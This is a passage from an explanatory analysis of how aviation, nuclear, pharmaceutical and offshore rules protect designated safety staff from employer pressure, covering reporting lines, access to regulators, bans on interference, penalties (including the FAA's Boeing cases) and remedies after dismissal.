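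Access to the accountable manager is useful because that executive controls the money. If an audit finds that the night shift has too few engineers, the compliance manager can raise it with someone who can pay for more. The certifying engineers on that shift don't have this right of access, and they may report to the maintenance manager whose aircraft is late.

In the United States, the eCFR's *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter* (section 119.65 of the federal aviation rules) requires an airline to have a full-time director of safety. The section lists this post alongside the directors of operations and maintenance but does not state whom the director reports to. The airline defines the director's duties and authority in its own manual. Separate safety management rules require the airline's designated managers to report regularly to an accountable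 executive, which gives a director with those duties access to top management.

The airline must tell the FAA within 10 days after the director of safety leaves or someone else takes over, but section 119.65 doesn't require the airline to give a reason. Smaller commuter and charter operators don't have to appoint a director of safety. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 135 of this chapter* lists only a director of operations, a chief pilot and a director of maintenance.

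Ships have a similar arrangement under the International Safety Management (ISM) Code, which also covers self-propelled mobile drilling units of at least 500 gross tonnage. The company must designate a person ashore with direct access to the highest level of management. This person monitors safety and pollution prevention on each vessel and ensures that the vessel gets enough resources and support from shore.

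The designated person ashore can help a crew when its own managers are the problem. Suppose the welder who smelled gas on a drilling rig thinks the test that cleared the job was careless. The welder can contact the designated person, who can take the concern to the chief executive without asking the rig manager. But the Code doesn't give the designated person authority to stop the drilling, and workers on a fixed platform can't rely on the Code at all.

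### Pay, ranking and removal

| Role | Separation from production | Access to senior management | Pay and removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear quality assurance staff | Sufficient independence from cost and schedule | Direct access | Nothing specific |
| Head of quality control at an EU drug maker | Independent of the head of production | A process for raising quality problems | Nothing specific |
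| QP in the EU | None required | The same process | Company must tell the authority if it unexpectedly replaces the QP |
| French responsible pharmacist | None; holds a management post | Already a senior manager | Company law lets the board remove a deputy chief executive |
| European compliance monitoring manager | May not audit their own work | Direct access to the accountable manager | Nothing specific on pay or dismissal |
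| US airline director of safety | None stated | Regular reports under safety management rules | Airline must tell the FAA of a change within 10 days |
| Designated person ashore | None stated | Direct access to the highest level | Nothing specific |

The rules in the table barely address who may set a safety person's pay, rank them against colleagues or remove them. Whistleblowing and employment law may offer a remedy afterwards, but these reporting rules don't stop a manager with a production target from making those decisions.

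Ranking is particularly hard to police because a small change can have a large effect. Suppose a company has to furlough 10 of its 100 engineers and scores each out of 100. An engineer who recently refused an approval would have scored 74, and the cut-off is 71. Her manager lowers her teamwork mark by four points, which puts her on the furlough list. The manager never mentions the refusal and may believe that she has become difficult to work with.

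Moving the decision to a more senior manager helps only if that manager has different incentives. Safety can carry little weight in executive pay. At Boeing in 2022, product safety accounted for about 4 percent of the annual executive bonus, according to the FAA's expert panel. That would be roughly $43,000 of a $1 million award. The board could also consider safety when it assessed an executive's individual performance, and the panel noted that the formula might have changed for 2023.

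### What happened when Boeing moved the line

Boeing changed its ODA unit's reporting lines in stages after the MAX crashes. In 2019, it announced that all its engineers would report up to the chief engineer, who reports directly to the chief executive. In 2020, the FAA proposed a fine partly because unit members in South Carolina had reported to managers outside the approved structure. In 2021, Boeing separated the unit's administration from the design engineers and business units. In 2022, it added an ombudsperson, a neutral adviser with whom unit members could raise concerns.

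The FAA's panel examined these changes for its February 2024 report. It reviewed seven surveys and more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, and conducted over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees. It found that managers could still retaliate through salary and furlough ranking despite the new structure.

Part of the problem was that the reorganisation was not fully carried out. Some engineers in the unit had little or no contact with their new, independent supervisors and still reported to the managers whom the reorganisation was meant to remove from their reporting line. Boeing's written procedures also still described the old structure.

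The panel found a similar conflict in how Boeing handled safety reports. Managers who decided pay, promotion and discipline might also have to investigate reports from their own reporting chain, so some employees hesitated to report concerns. Many also distrusted the anonymity of Speak Up, Boeing's internal reporting system, and preferred to tell their manager directly. The panel could not verify that Boeing recorded and resolved those informal reports systematically.

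An independent reporting line inside the company also doesn't help if the regulator's managers side with the company. FAA staff described cases in which Boeing reached agreements with FAA management that overruled both the unit member and the FAA team overseeing the unit, without consulting either. The panel recommended that FAA managers consult the oversight team before deciding such disputes.

The panel's evidence shows that managers had opportunities to retaliate, but not how often they did. Boeing gave the panel no measurements showing whether the changes were working. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more cautious. Some employees told the panel that an expected raise had not come after they brought up safety concerns, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. Boeing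 responded that it strictly prohibits retaliation. A missing raise can have other causes, and the panel did not rule on individual cases.

The panel made 53 recommendations. It told Boeing to finish the reorganisation, find a way to measure its effect and create an investigation process independent enough for employees to trust. It also asked Boeing and the FAA to consider removing company supervisors from the yearly audit of engineers' delegated work. But it did not explicitly tell Boeing to take salary decisions or furlough ranking away from those supervisors.

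In September 2024, the FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations and promised to track each one, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). That commits the FAA to following Boeing's progress, but it doesn't show that unit members' pay is now safe from managers whose demands they refuse. Even a complete reorganisation would have limits, because the employee who pressed a unit member in the FAA's 2025 case worked outside the unit.

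### Does independence isolate safety staff?

Separating safety staff from production can make them worse at their job. They need to know which test failed, which supplier changed a part and which step the night shift skipped. People in production usually learn these things first. Safety staff who work closely with a design team can also correct problems while the product is still being designed. If they learn of a problem just before delivery, their only option may be to refuse approval.

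Boeing's experience somewhat supports this objection. Unit members and their colleagues told the panel that they hesitated to work together on compliance questions, and some people saw heated technical discussions as interference. A rule against pressuring unit members can therefore discourage the ordinary arguments that engineers need to have. The panel recommended that Boeing clarify that unit members could mentor colleagues and help them prepare their evidence without compromising anyone's independence.

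Some engineers outside Washington state also felt isolated from work and decisions, and had little organised mentoring. The panel thought poor information sharing during design might be hampering engineering in some parts of the company. But it attributed much of the isolation to distance from the main sites, so these findings don't show that an independent reporting line caused it.

Direct access answers part of the objection because a company can add it to an ordinary reporting line. The American nuclear rule requires direct access but leaves the reporting structure to the company. A safety engineer can work in the design team, report to its manager day to day and still take a dispute to an executive.

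But the engineer has to be willing to use that access. Going over a manager's head once a year looks like an accusation, and everybody will know who made it. A monthly meeting with the executive would make the contact less conspicuous, since the engineer would attend whether or not there was a dispute.

Even with this access, the manager still decides the engineer's next pay review. The company could give that decision to a supervisor in a separate safety department while the engineer continues to work with the design team. But the engineer may barely know that supervisor, as happened to the Boeing engineers with their new supervisors. A supervisor who rarely sees the work has to ask someone how good it is, and the obvious person is the manager whose aircraft the engineer has just refused to approve. To avoid this, the supervisor would have to know the work well enough to judge it, or ask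 several colleagues who had no stake in the approval.

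## Can they go straight to the regulator?

When a safety person takes a dispute to the chief executive, the chief executive may also want to keep the delivery date. If so, only the regulator can still overrule the company.

Some laws require a safety person to report certain disagreements to the regulator. Others only stop the company from forbidding contact and leave the choice to the employee. At American nuclear plants, the regulator has inspectors working on site, so an employee can raise a concern in person.

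Contacting the regulator is easier to defend afterwards when the law requires it. A manager may treat a voluntary call as disloyal, but would find it hard to criticise an employee publicly for obeying the law.

### The French duty to report a disagreement

In France, a responsible pharmacist who disagrees with one of the company's governing bodies about how to apply public health rules "shall inform" the director general of ANSM, the French medicines agency (Public Health Code, Article R.5124-36). The article makes no exception for minor disagreements or those the company expects to settle.

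Suppose the batch with the unexplained 83 percent assay is in a French factory. The sales director wants to release it and the responsible pharmacist refuses. The pharmacist doesn't have to report this yet, because a sales director is not a governing body.

The sales director then persuades the chief executive, who takes the matter to the board. The pharmacist has a right to take part in the discussion, because it affects the pharmacist's duties, and says that nobody has explained the low result. The board still wants the batch released. The pharmacist must now inform the agency personally. The article sets no deadline or required form, but a careful pharmacist would write the same day and attach both test results.

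The article doesn't require the agency to reply, hear both sides or settle the dispute. The agency has only its ordinary powers, which include inspecting the factory, ordering the company to correct breaches and suspending a product that endangers health. It may decide that the pharmacist is wrong, or may not deal with the letter for weeks.

The letter doesn't change the medicine's status either. The batch stays in quarantine because it has no certificate, so a slow response from the agency costs the company money but doesn't expose patients. If the batch were already in pharmacies and the board opposed a recall, the same delay would leave patients taking the medicine. The pharmacist could still try to start a recall, since recalls are also the pharmacist's job.

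The company may respond by replacing the pharmacist. Under the French Public Health Code's *Article R5124-35*, it must tell the agency within a month of appointing a successor, and the online portal for these notices also records departures, according to ANSM. An official who received the pharmacist's letter could therefore see that the pharmacist had since left. Under *Article R5124-37* of the same code, the former pharmacist can ask the profession's governing body for an opinion on whether they failed in their public health duties. The governing body must hear both sides before giving its opinion, which doesn't restore the job but could help the pharmacist answer a claim of incompetence.

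The duty has one obvious weakness: a pharmacist who gives in before the board meets has no disagreement to report.

### Permission to call the FAA

Since 2020, federal law has protected direct contact between ODA unit members and the FAA. Under section 44736 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, neither the company nor the head of the FAA may prohibit a unit member from communicating with FAA staff or seeking their advice. FAA staff are also free to contact unit members. It makes sense that the law binds the agency as well as the company, because FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against its unit members.

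For makers of large airliners and their engines, the FAA must also assign advisers to the unit members who decide whether designs comply, and the advisers must stay in regular contact with them. A unit member with a doubt about a design therefore already knows someone at the agency, and a call need not look like a complaint.

The FAA's *Updated Policy on Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference* (2024) allowed a company to suggest that unit members ask colleagues first, but not to stop them from contacting the agency "for any purpose". The company's procedures manual had to state that they could contact the agency without restriction. They could speak to the FAA team that oversees the company or use the agency's hotline.

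The policy's protection against reprisal was narrower. It warned companies against changing unit members' pay, duties or employment status because they had reported interference or considered reporting it. If a unit member called the FAA about a doubtful wiring design and the company moved her to another job a month later, the warning would not clearly have covered her, because she had reported a technical doubt rather than interference. She might still have a claim under whistleblowing law.

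That policy expired on 7 September 2025. The FAA issued a permanent order on 1 October. According to the Federal Register (2025), it covers both interference and communication with the agency. The statutory right to contact the FAA did not depend on the policy and continued throughout.

European law gives offshore workers a similar choice. Article 22 of the EU's 2013 directive on offshore safety requires national authorities to accept confidential reports of safety concerns from anyone and to investigate them without revealing who made them. Operators must tell their employees and contractors how to make these reports. The welder who smelled gas could therefore report a careless test to the authority without asking the rig manager.

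In aviation, EU Regulation 376/2014 requires certain people to report serious safety events and lets anyone report other events. Article 16 bars employers from penalising staff on the basis of these reports, except in cases such as wilful misconduct. The system is built around events that endanger aircraft, so it suits an engineer who finds a cracked part better than one whose manager keeps asking for a signature.

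### Inspectors at the plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at operating nuclear power plants. The company that runs the plant must give them office space and let them move around the site much as its own employees do. A reactor operator who thinks a manager is interpreting the technical specifications too loosely can raise it with an inspector who knows the plant and may have seen the equipment fail.

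Resident inspectors can also notice problems that nobody reports, though they can't watch every shift. An employee who worries that colleagues might see them visit the inspectors' office can use the Commission's allegation programme, which takes reports from anyone about possible wrongdoing or safety failings at the companies it regulates.

In 1986, Duke Power received a violation notice for allegedly discriminating against an employee. According to the NRC's *Employee Protection from Employers for Revealing Safety Violations*, the agency's position was that the law protects workers who report safety problems to their employer, even if they never contact the regulator. If the law protected only reports to the regulator, a cautious employee would have a reason to call the government before telling the person who could fix the problem.

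### Contracts that forbid talking

A right to call the regulator does little for someone who has signed it away. Suppose a nuclear plant lays off a quality inspector and offers her $60,000 if she promises not to discuss the plant with anyone. She needs the money, but the promise would stop her from discussing the doubtful weld she reported last year.

The company cannot lawfully include that promise if it extends to the regulator. Under section 50.7(f) of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), no agreement affecting the terms of employment, including one that settles a retaliation complaint, may "prohibit, restrict, or otherwise discourage" protected activity. Parallel rules in the Code for other companies that the Commission regulates still contained the same ban in August 2026.

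The word "discourage" makes this ban broader than the FAA's statute, which only stops a company from prohibiting contact. For example, a clause requiring a nuclear worker to warn the company's lawyers before speaking to the Commission would probably discourage the conversation without prohibiting it. The nuclear ban also covers agreements that discourage workers from reporting problems to their own employer.

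The ban contains no exception for trade secrets. The company may still forbid the inspector to give a reactor drawing to a competitor, but it can't use a confidentiality clause to stop her from showing the drawing to the Commission as evidence of a possible violation. The Commission can keep commercial secrets out of its public records.

In other industries, American workers can rely on the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. It protects people from liability under trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. The nuclear ban also protects reports on "other matters within NRC's regulatory responsibilities". This difference matters to an engineer who thinks a design is dangerous but can't identify a rule it breaks.

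### What happens to nuclear allegations

The NRC reports that concerns raised through its allegation programme fell by 12 percent in 2024. Over the previous five years, the agency substantiated an average of about 22 percent of reactor concerns and 47 percent of radioactive materials concerns. The remaining concerns may still have been true, since an inspector may lack the evidence to confirm one.

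Discrimination, the Commission's term for retaliation, was the largest single category of concerns nationally. Many people therefore approach the Commission after their company has allegedly punished them, when it is too late to prevent the harm. But wrongdoing becomes the largest category if it includes falsified records and counterfeit parts. Companies themselves identified 48 percent of the wrongdoing concerns.

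The agency also publishes figures for individual plants. The table totals the allegations received for six of them between January 2022 and June 2026, using the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* (2026), its figures on regulatory action (NRC, 2026), and its *Reactor Discrimination Allegations by CY Received* (2026). The last column counts only complaints with enough initial support to suggest that retaliation may have occurred.

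| Plant | Allegations | Substantiated and led to regulatory action | Discrimination complaints with initial support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saint Lucie | 35 | 9 | 0 |
| South Texas Project | 26 | 6 | 2 |
| Salem/Hope Creek | 21 | 5 | 2 |
| River Bend | 20 | 11 | 2 |
| Palisades | 19 | 3 | 2 |
| Palo Verde | 19 | 1 | 1 |

Across all operating reactors, 88 discrimination complaints passed that initial test in four and a half years. Twelve concerned the two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia.

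Most people who use the programme are insiders. People at the site made 18 of the 19 allegations at Palo Verde and 17 of the 19 at Palisades, according to the NRC's *Reactor Allegations from Onsite Sources by CY Received* (2026).

These numbers are a poor way to rank plants. Saint Lucie had 4 allegations in 2023, 21 in 2024 and 3 in 2025. One dispute can produce several allegations, and some recent cases may still be open. A low count can mean that a plant is well run, that its managers resolve concerns themselves, or that its workers are afraid to call.

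### Can a report stay confidential?

Confidentiality best protects the person who made a report when many others could have made it. If 40 engineers knew about a fault, a manager who learns of a report has 40 people to suspect. If only the QP had seen the file, the manager will know who reported it even with the name removed.

The rules that create these roles also make the holders easy to identify. Another section of the U.S. Code requires a company that designs aircraft to record each unit member's name, responsibilities and sample signature. *La reconnaissance de l'expérience pratique du pharmacien responsable français*, from France's professional body for pharmacists, the Ordre des pharmaciens, calls the responsible pharmacist the authorities' single point of contact. The board already knows who disagrees with it and who must write to the agency, so the French duty doesn't depend on secrecy.

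Anonymous surveys have the same problem in small groups. The FAA's 2024 policy required companies to survey every unit member anonymously each year about unreported interference. The law defines an ODA unit as two or more people, and in a unit of two, each member can work out who wrote the other answer. An answer can be hard to trace in a unit as large as Boeing's.

An investigation can also reveal who made the report. Under the same policy, if a unit member reported interference directly to the FAA, the agency could ask the company to investigate. This was separate from the interference reports that companies must send to the FAA by law. A company employee investigated and had to establish who did what and when. That employee would find it hard to investigate a complaint that a manager demanded one particular signature without revealing whose signature it was.

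Congress has restricted what the FAA can publish from several voluntary safety programmes unless the agency first removes anything likely to identify the people or companies involved. This keeps an engineer's name from the public, but the employer may still learn it, because employers often run the programmes that collect the reports.

### What the regulator can and will do

A regulator may not act on a good report in time. The FAA, for example, doesn't have enough staff to send an engineer to every disputed inspection. A regulator may also lack authority over the problem. If the technical specifications still allow a reactor to run, a resident inspector can't treat the operator's wish to shut it down as proof of a violation.

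Political pressure can affect how a regulator receives bad news. In 2025, President Trump ordered an overhaul of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to help companies build more nuclear power. By June 2026, the agency had revised its reactor oversight programme and the programme its staff use to dispute its decisions, according to Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026). Neither change shows that the Commission now handles workers' allegations less well. But a worker whose concern might delay a restart depends on inspectors who can disagree with their managers, so the staff dispute programme also matters to people outside the agency.

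Contact with the regulator can also damage trust inside the company. Colleagues may stop telling a QP about small deviations if they expect each one to reach an inspector, and the QP would then know less about the next batch. This is a reason to raise most problems internally first, but it doesn't justify requiring permission to contact the regulator.

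## What can the state do to a company that pressures them?

Suppose a manager tells an ODA unit member to sign for a 737 by Friday or look for another job. She refuses, a mechanic fixes the fault, and the manager never carries out his threat. A law against retaliation may not help her, because such laws usually require some harm to her employment, and she has kept her job, pay and title. But the manager still tried to change a safety decision by frightening the person who had to make it, and he may try again with someone less likely to refuse.

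A manager breaks a ban on interference when he threatens a designated safety person, even if he never acts on the threat and she never gives in. The regulator can therefore act while she is still in her job, and she doesn't have to sue her employer.

The two bans also require different evidence. To prove retaliation, an investigator has to show why the company made an employment decision, and the company will usually have another explanation. To prove interference, the investigator mainly has to show what the manager said or did. An email from the manager telling the safety person to sign tonight or be replaced is strong evidence by itself.

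### The ban in American aviation law

In December 2020, after the 737 MAX crashes, Congress made it unlawful for supervisors at certain aircraft manufacturers to interfere with a unit member's authorised work. The ban (49 U.S.C. § 44742) applies to companies that hold an ODA and make transport category airplanes, which are mainly airliners and larger business jets.

The section defines two kinds of interference. The first is "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as harassment or threats, that a reasonable person would conclude was meant to improperly influence a unit member. The FAA doesn't have to prove what the manager intended. The second is giving unit members other duties that conflict with their work for the FAA. For example, a company might make the same engineer responsible for delivering an aircraft by Friday and deciding whether it is airworthy. The FAA's 2024 policy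 treated such a conflict as interference regardless of the company's intent.

The words "blatant or egregious" exclude a lot of ordinary pressure. A manager who politely asks an inspector how things are going four times in an afternoon may be as hard to resist as one who shouts, but he probably hasn't broken this law. The ban also covers only supervisors, so a salesman with no staff or an airline's representative collecting the aircraft could threaten the inspector without breaking it.

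An older rule fills some of these gaps by holding the company responsible. Section 183.57 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires every ODA holder, not just makers of large aircraft, to give its unit members enough authority to do their work. The holder must also ensure that no conflicting duties "or other interference" affects that work. The pressure doesn't have to be blatant or come from a supervisor, so the company may be responsible even if a salesman threatens an inspector.

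The FAA has penalised Boeing for pressure that the unit members resisted. A company could argue that such pressure doesn't break the older rule because it doesn't affect the inspector's work, but the FAA does not seem to accept this argument.

### How a report reaches the FAA

Section 44742 requires a unit member at a maker of large aircraft to report interference promptly to an office inside the company. That office must investigate and send the report to the FAA, along with its findings and any action the company has taken.

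The FAA's 2024 policy set deadlines for these steps. The company had two business days to tell the FAA team that oversaw it about the allegation, 30 days to finish its investigation and another 15 to send the results. The FAA team then had 30 days to propose a response, a separate Interference Review Team had 30 days to check it, and the first team had 15 more to tell the company the outcome. If every step took the full time allowed, without extensions, the FAA would reach its decision 120 days after the report, and the company could have delivered the disputed aircraft months before then.

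The review team's job was to check that the facts supported any finding of no interference. The check was useful because the company was investigating its own managers, and the FAA team that reviewed the result worked with the company all year.

According to the FAA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ); Airmen Certification (AC) Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) policy* (2026), the order that replaced this policy requires unit members to take training on interference and to report any interference either to the ODA administrator, who runs the unit for the company, or directly to the FAA.

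A government watchdog found in October 2024 that the FAA had been unable to resolve allegations of undue pressure on Boeing's unit members (Shepardson, 2025, *FAA Proposes to Fine Boeing $3.1M Over Widespread Safety Violations*).

### What the law charges for pressure

The Department of Transportation's *Revisions to Civil Penalty Amounts, 2025* (2024) lists the maximum fines. They still apply in 2026 because the White House budget office (OMB) cancelled this year's inflation adjustment in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

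| Violation | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| A supervisor interferes with a unit member | $1,875 |
| A company breaks a general aviation safety rule | $75,000 |
| A manufacturer knowingly presents a nonconforming aircraft for its first airworthiness certificate | $1,212,278 |

A manager who threatens an inspector therefore risks a $1,875 fine, while a company that knowingly presents the bad aircraft risks almost 650 times as much. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil penalties*, each day a violation continues is a separate violation, so a manager who continued the threats for five days could owe $9,375.

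The FAA might be able to seek a larger penalty, because the same statute sets a higher limit, now $17,062 adjusted for inflation, for individuals who break most of the rules in the chapter that contains section 44742. But section 44742 refers specifically to the lower limit, and so does the Department of Transportation's table. Even the higher amount could be less than a manager's yearly bonus.

### The South Carolina cases

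The FAA opened its two 2020 cases against Boeing before Congress passed the ban, so it proposed penalties against the company, not the managers. In August 2020, it proposed penalties totaling $1.25 million for events at Boeing's South Carolina plant.

The larger case, for about $1.07 million, covered the unapproved reporting lines, which the FAA dated between November 2017 and July 2019. It also covered alleged pressure on unit members between September 2018 and May 2019. The smaller case, for $184,522, concerned the inspection of one 787-9 on 26 February 2020. Boeing allegedly failed to follow its quality control procedures and pressured unit members or interfered with the inspection.

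Boeing and the FAA settled both cases in February 2021. Under the agreement published by the FAA, Boeing would pay $1,217,854, which was $33,333 less than the FAA had proposed. The FAA reduced the amount because, after further investigation of "the adequacy of the evidence", it decided not to seek a penalty for the allegation that Boeing had retaliated against an ODA unit manager for reporting undue pressure.

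The FAA did not rule out retaliation. Its decision is consistent with interference being easier to prove than retaliation, but the parties settled before the evidence was tested at a hearing, so the case can't show how much easier it is.

The small reduction also shows that, even with sufficient evidence, the alleged retaliation would have accounted for less than 3 percent of Boeing's proposed penalty. The manager would have received none of the money and couldn't rely on the settlement either, because it gives rights only to the FAA and Boeing.

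News reports gave a much larger total for the settlement because the FAA announced another penalty on the same day. The FAA (2021) said that Boeing would pay $6.6 million, but $5.4 million of this was for failing to meet a 2015 agreement to improve compliance, for which Boeing had already paid $12 million when it signed. Only $1.21 million was for the South Carolina cases, and part of that was for the reporting structure and quality control failures. Boeing said the announcement "fairly resolves" the earlier penalty actions, according to Insurance Journal (2021).

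Boeing agreed that the FAA could count the alleged violations as part of the company's violation history. This was perhaps the most useful term for the FAA, although it cost Boeing nothing immediately. The FAA can use such a history to justify a larger fine later, or to suspend a company's certificate if earlier fines have not changed its behaviour.

### The fine Boeing paid in 2026

In September 2025, the FAA proposed fines totalling $3,139,319 against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The fines covered pressure on a unit member to sign off a noncompliant 737 MAX, hundreds of quality system violations, and two unairworthy aircraft that Boeing had presented for certificates.

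The FAA said it had used its maximum penalty authority but did not say how much of the total was for the pressure. The general limit for a company in 2024 was $41,577 per violation. If the FAA counted the pressure as one violation on one day, the penalty for it was just over 1 percent of the total.

Section 44742 was in force by then, but the FAA announced no fine against the employee. It said the person worked outside the ODA unit but did not say whether they were a supervisor. If they weren't, the ban on interference would not have applied to them, and the FAA could only have acted against Boeing.

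Boeing said at the time that it was reviewing the proposed penalty. It also pointed to a safety and quality plan it had put in place the previous year under FAA oversight, according to McGraw Hill's *FAA Seeks $3.1 Million in Fines from Boeing* (2025).

Boeing paid the full fine in January 2026, but the payment became public only in September, when the FAA and Boeing confirmed it to Reuters, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026). This secrecy weakened whatever deterrent effect the fine had, because other manufacturers could not learn from the payment and a Boeing inspector under pressure that spring would not have known that the company had paid a fine in the last case.

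Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired a committee that investigated Boeing, had already called the fine inadequate and said the company could easily absorb such fines as a cost of doing business.

### Is the fine larger than the cost of delay?

The 2025 fine is tiny compared with Boeing's output. If a 737 MAX sells for $50 million after discounts, the fine would be about 6 percent of the price of one aircraft. At 38 aircraft a month, Boeing's factory would produce the value of the fine in a little over an hour.

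But a manager who pressures an inspector is usually trying to avoid a delay to one aircraft, which costs much less than the aircraft. If the company pays 8 percent a year to borrow money, a one-day delay in receiving $50 million costs it about $11,000. Today's maximum fine for a single violation by a company, $75,000, equals the cost of about a week's delay. If the FAA always caught the manager, it would not make financial sense for the company to let him pressure inspectors to save a day or two.

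The FAA will not discover every case of pressure. If it discovers one in ten, the company's expected fine is only $7,500, less than the cost of one day's delay. The FAA could double the expected fine either by doubling the fine itself or by discovering twice as many cases. Since it relies largely on unit members to report pressure, protecting them from retaliation also makes the fines more effective.

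In some cases the temptation is greater than these figures show. A late aircraft may also trigger a penalty under the airline's contract, or block a space the factory needs for the next one. The manager making the decision doesn't pay the company's fine, so a bonus for meeting the delivery target can matter more to them than a fine of any size.

### Barring managers from nuclear work

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's main rule bans retaliation rather than interference. Section 50.7 of its regulations forbids licensees, licence applicants and the contractors of either to discriminate against an employee for protected activity. The Commission can fine a company that breaks this rule, or refuse, suspend or revoke its licence.

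The maximum fine is about $372,000 per violation per day. Under its enforcement policy, the Commission bases the starting amount on the seriousness of the violation, and it treats retaliation by a senior executive as more serious than retaliation by a first-line supervisor. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $40 per megawatt-hour earns $960,000 a day, so the maximum fine for one day's violation equals about nine hours of revenue.

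The Commission can also act against the manager personally. Section 50.5 forbids employees of licensees and contractors from engaging in deliberate misconduct that causes the company to break the Commission's rules. If a plant manager knowingly demotes an engineer for reporting a doubtful weld, the company has broken section 50.7 and the manager has broken section 50.5.

The Commission seldom fines individuals for this. It can instead send them a formal notice of violation or bar them from work it licenses, often for one to five years. In 2020, it proposed fining the Tennessee Valley Authority for alleged retaliation and took action against individual managers.

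A ban from licensed work can cost a manager far more than the FAA's $1,875 fine for interfering with an ODA unit member. If a nuclear manager earning $200,000 a year is barred for three years and can find only a $100,000 job outside the industry, he loses $300,000, or 160 times the fine. He can't avoid the ban by moving to another nuclear plant, and a bonus from his employer is unlikely to make up for the lost pay.

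However, the misconduct must be deliberate. If a manager convinces himself that the engineer who reported the weld is simply difficult to work with, the Commission would have to prove that he knew he was punishing her for the report. The FAA faced a similar problem in South Carolina.

The nuclear rules are also less clear about pressure that fails. Section 50.7 covers dismissal and other actions that affect an employee's pay or conditions, so a threat that the manager never carries out may not count. Section 50.5 might help in some cases because it also covers misconduct that would have caused a violation if nobody had detected it.

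Suppose a manager knowingly orders an operator to keep a reactor running after the 72-hour repair limit and the time allowed for shutdown have expired. The operator refuses and shuts it down. The Commission could argue that the manager broke section 50.5, though he could reply that the operator's refusal, rather than detection, prevented the violation. The argument would be weaker still if no limit had expired and the operator had refused on a safety judgement. The Commission can write to a company about a chilled work environment and ask how it will fix the problem, but this doesn't punish the manager.

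### Medicines and offshore work

EU medicines law has no explicit equivalent to section 44742. The closest provision is Article 46 of Directive 2001/83, which requires a manufacturer to enable the QP to carry out the role, for example by providing the necessary facilities. A regulator could argue that a site director who threatens the QP over the unexplained 83 percent assay is hindering that work.

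Under Article 118, the national authority may suspend or revoke a company's manufacturing authorisation if the company doesn't comply with Article 46. But the directive doesn't define pressure or set a fine for the director. To punish a single threat, a regulator would have to stretch a general duty to cover it, and might then have only a very heavy penalty available.

The American manufacturing rules require the quality control unit to have authority to reject drugs, but they don't forbid managers to pressure its staff. If a manager persuades an analyst to approve a batch that fails its specifications, the FDA can act against the company for the batch. If the analyst refuses and the company rejects the batch, the FDA has much weaker grounds to act.

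US offshore rules have a similar gap. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement can fine an operator roughly $55,000 a day for a violation, such as having no stop-work procedure, and can shut down a facility. But the rule on stop-work authority doesn't make it a separate offence for a supervisor to tell a welder who reported smelling gas to keep quiet next time.

SOLAS, the main international treaty on safety at sea, forbids a ship's owner, its charterer, the company operating it and "any other person" from preventing or restricting any decision that the ship's master judges necessary for safety or for protecting the marine environment. A charterer therefore has no right to order a ship to sail when its master is waiting out a storm, even if the delay loses the charterer money.

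This rule is broader than the American aviation ban because it also covers people outside the company. But it protects only the master, so it can help on a mobile drilling unit that counts as a ship but not on a fixed platform. It forbids preventing or restricting the master's decisions, so it may not cover a threat that the master ignores. Enforcement depends largely on the country where the ship is registered.

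### Taking away the company's authority

Regulators can also take away something the company needs to operate. For an aircraft manufacturer, that may be the ODA. The FAA calls the ODA a privilege, not a right, reviews it for renewal every two to five years, and may suspend or terminate it at any time. The agency can also remove just one of the ODA unit's functions.

The FAA took away Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX and the 787, and did not announce its full return until 17 July 2026, according to Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026). After a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, the agency also grounded 171 aircraft of that model and limited Boeing's production to 38 aircraft a month until October 2025.

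Such measures cost far more than the fines. If a production limit delays even one $50 million aircraft a month, it holds back about 16 times the 2025 fine each time. Boeing may eventually get the money, but it must pay its workers and suppliers while it waits.

However, the FAA imposed these measures after crashes, production defects and the door plug accident, not to punish pressure on unit members. A manager who pressures an inspector over an otherwise safe aircraft has little reason to expect the same response.

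The Nuclear Regulatory Commission went further in 1996, when it ordered the owner of the Millstone plant in Connecticut to keep its reactors shut down until it fixed how it treated employees who raised safety concerns. The owner also had to hire an independent organisation to oversee the work. The company could not sell electricity from the reactors until the Commission was satisfied, so its treatment of employees directly affected its income.

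Such powerful measures also hurt people who did nothing wrong. If the FAA terminates an ODA, the agency's own inspectors have to take over thousands of checks, and airlines may wait months for aircraft. The unit members who resisted the pressure also lose their authority. If a medicines regulator closes a factory because its director threatened the QP, patients may run out of treatment. Regulators and companies both know this, so the threat is less believable when the misconduct is a single conversation.

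The FAA could use its power more narrowly. When a unit member reports a credible threat, it could take back certification of the aircraft involved and the next ten on the same production line, and have its own inspectors do the work. This would take less staff time than taking over the whole unit. It would also make pressure self-defeating, because a manager who threatened an inspector to get an aircraft out by Friday would have to wait for an FAA inspector instead.

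## What can a dismissed safety person win, and how often do they win it?

Suppose a company inspects aircraft engine parts for cracks with cameras that contain a radioactive source. The safety manager finds that the shutter on a repaired camera sticks, which could expose the crew to radiation. She refuses to release the camera for use, even though a customer is waiting for the parts. On 1 March the company dismisses her, citing a breakdown of trust.

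A dismissed safety person has to prove different things in different countries. In the United States, she must show that her refusal contributed to the dismissal. In Britain, the refusal must have been the main reason. In Germany, a company may dismiss its radiation protection officer only for serious cause, whatever motive it gives.

### The American complaint statutes

American law gives a dismissed safety person no general right to keep her job, so she needs a statute that covers her industry. The nuclear statute, 42 U.S.C. 5851, covers her if her employer holds a licence for its radioactive source. It also covers employees of licence applicants, of their contractors and of many Department of Energy contractors, according to the text in OSHA's *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)*. OSHA, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, is the Department of Labor agency that investigates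 these complaints.

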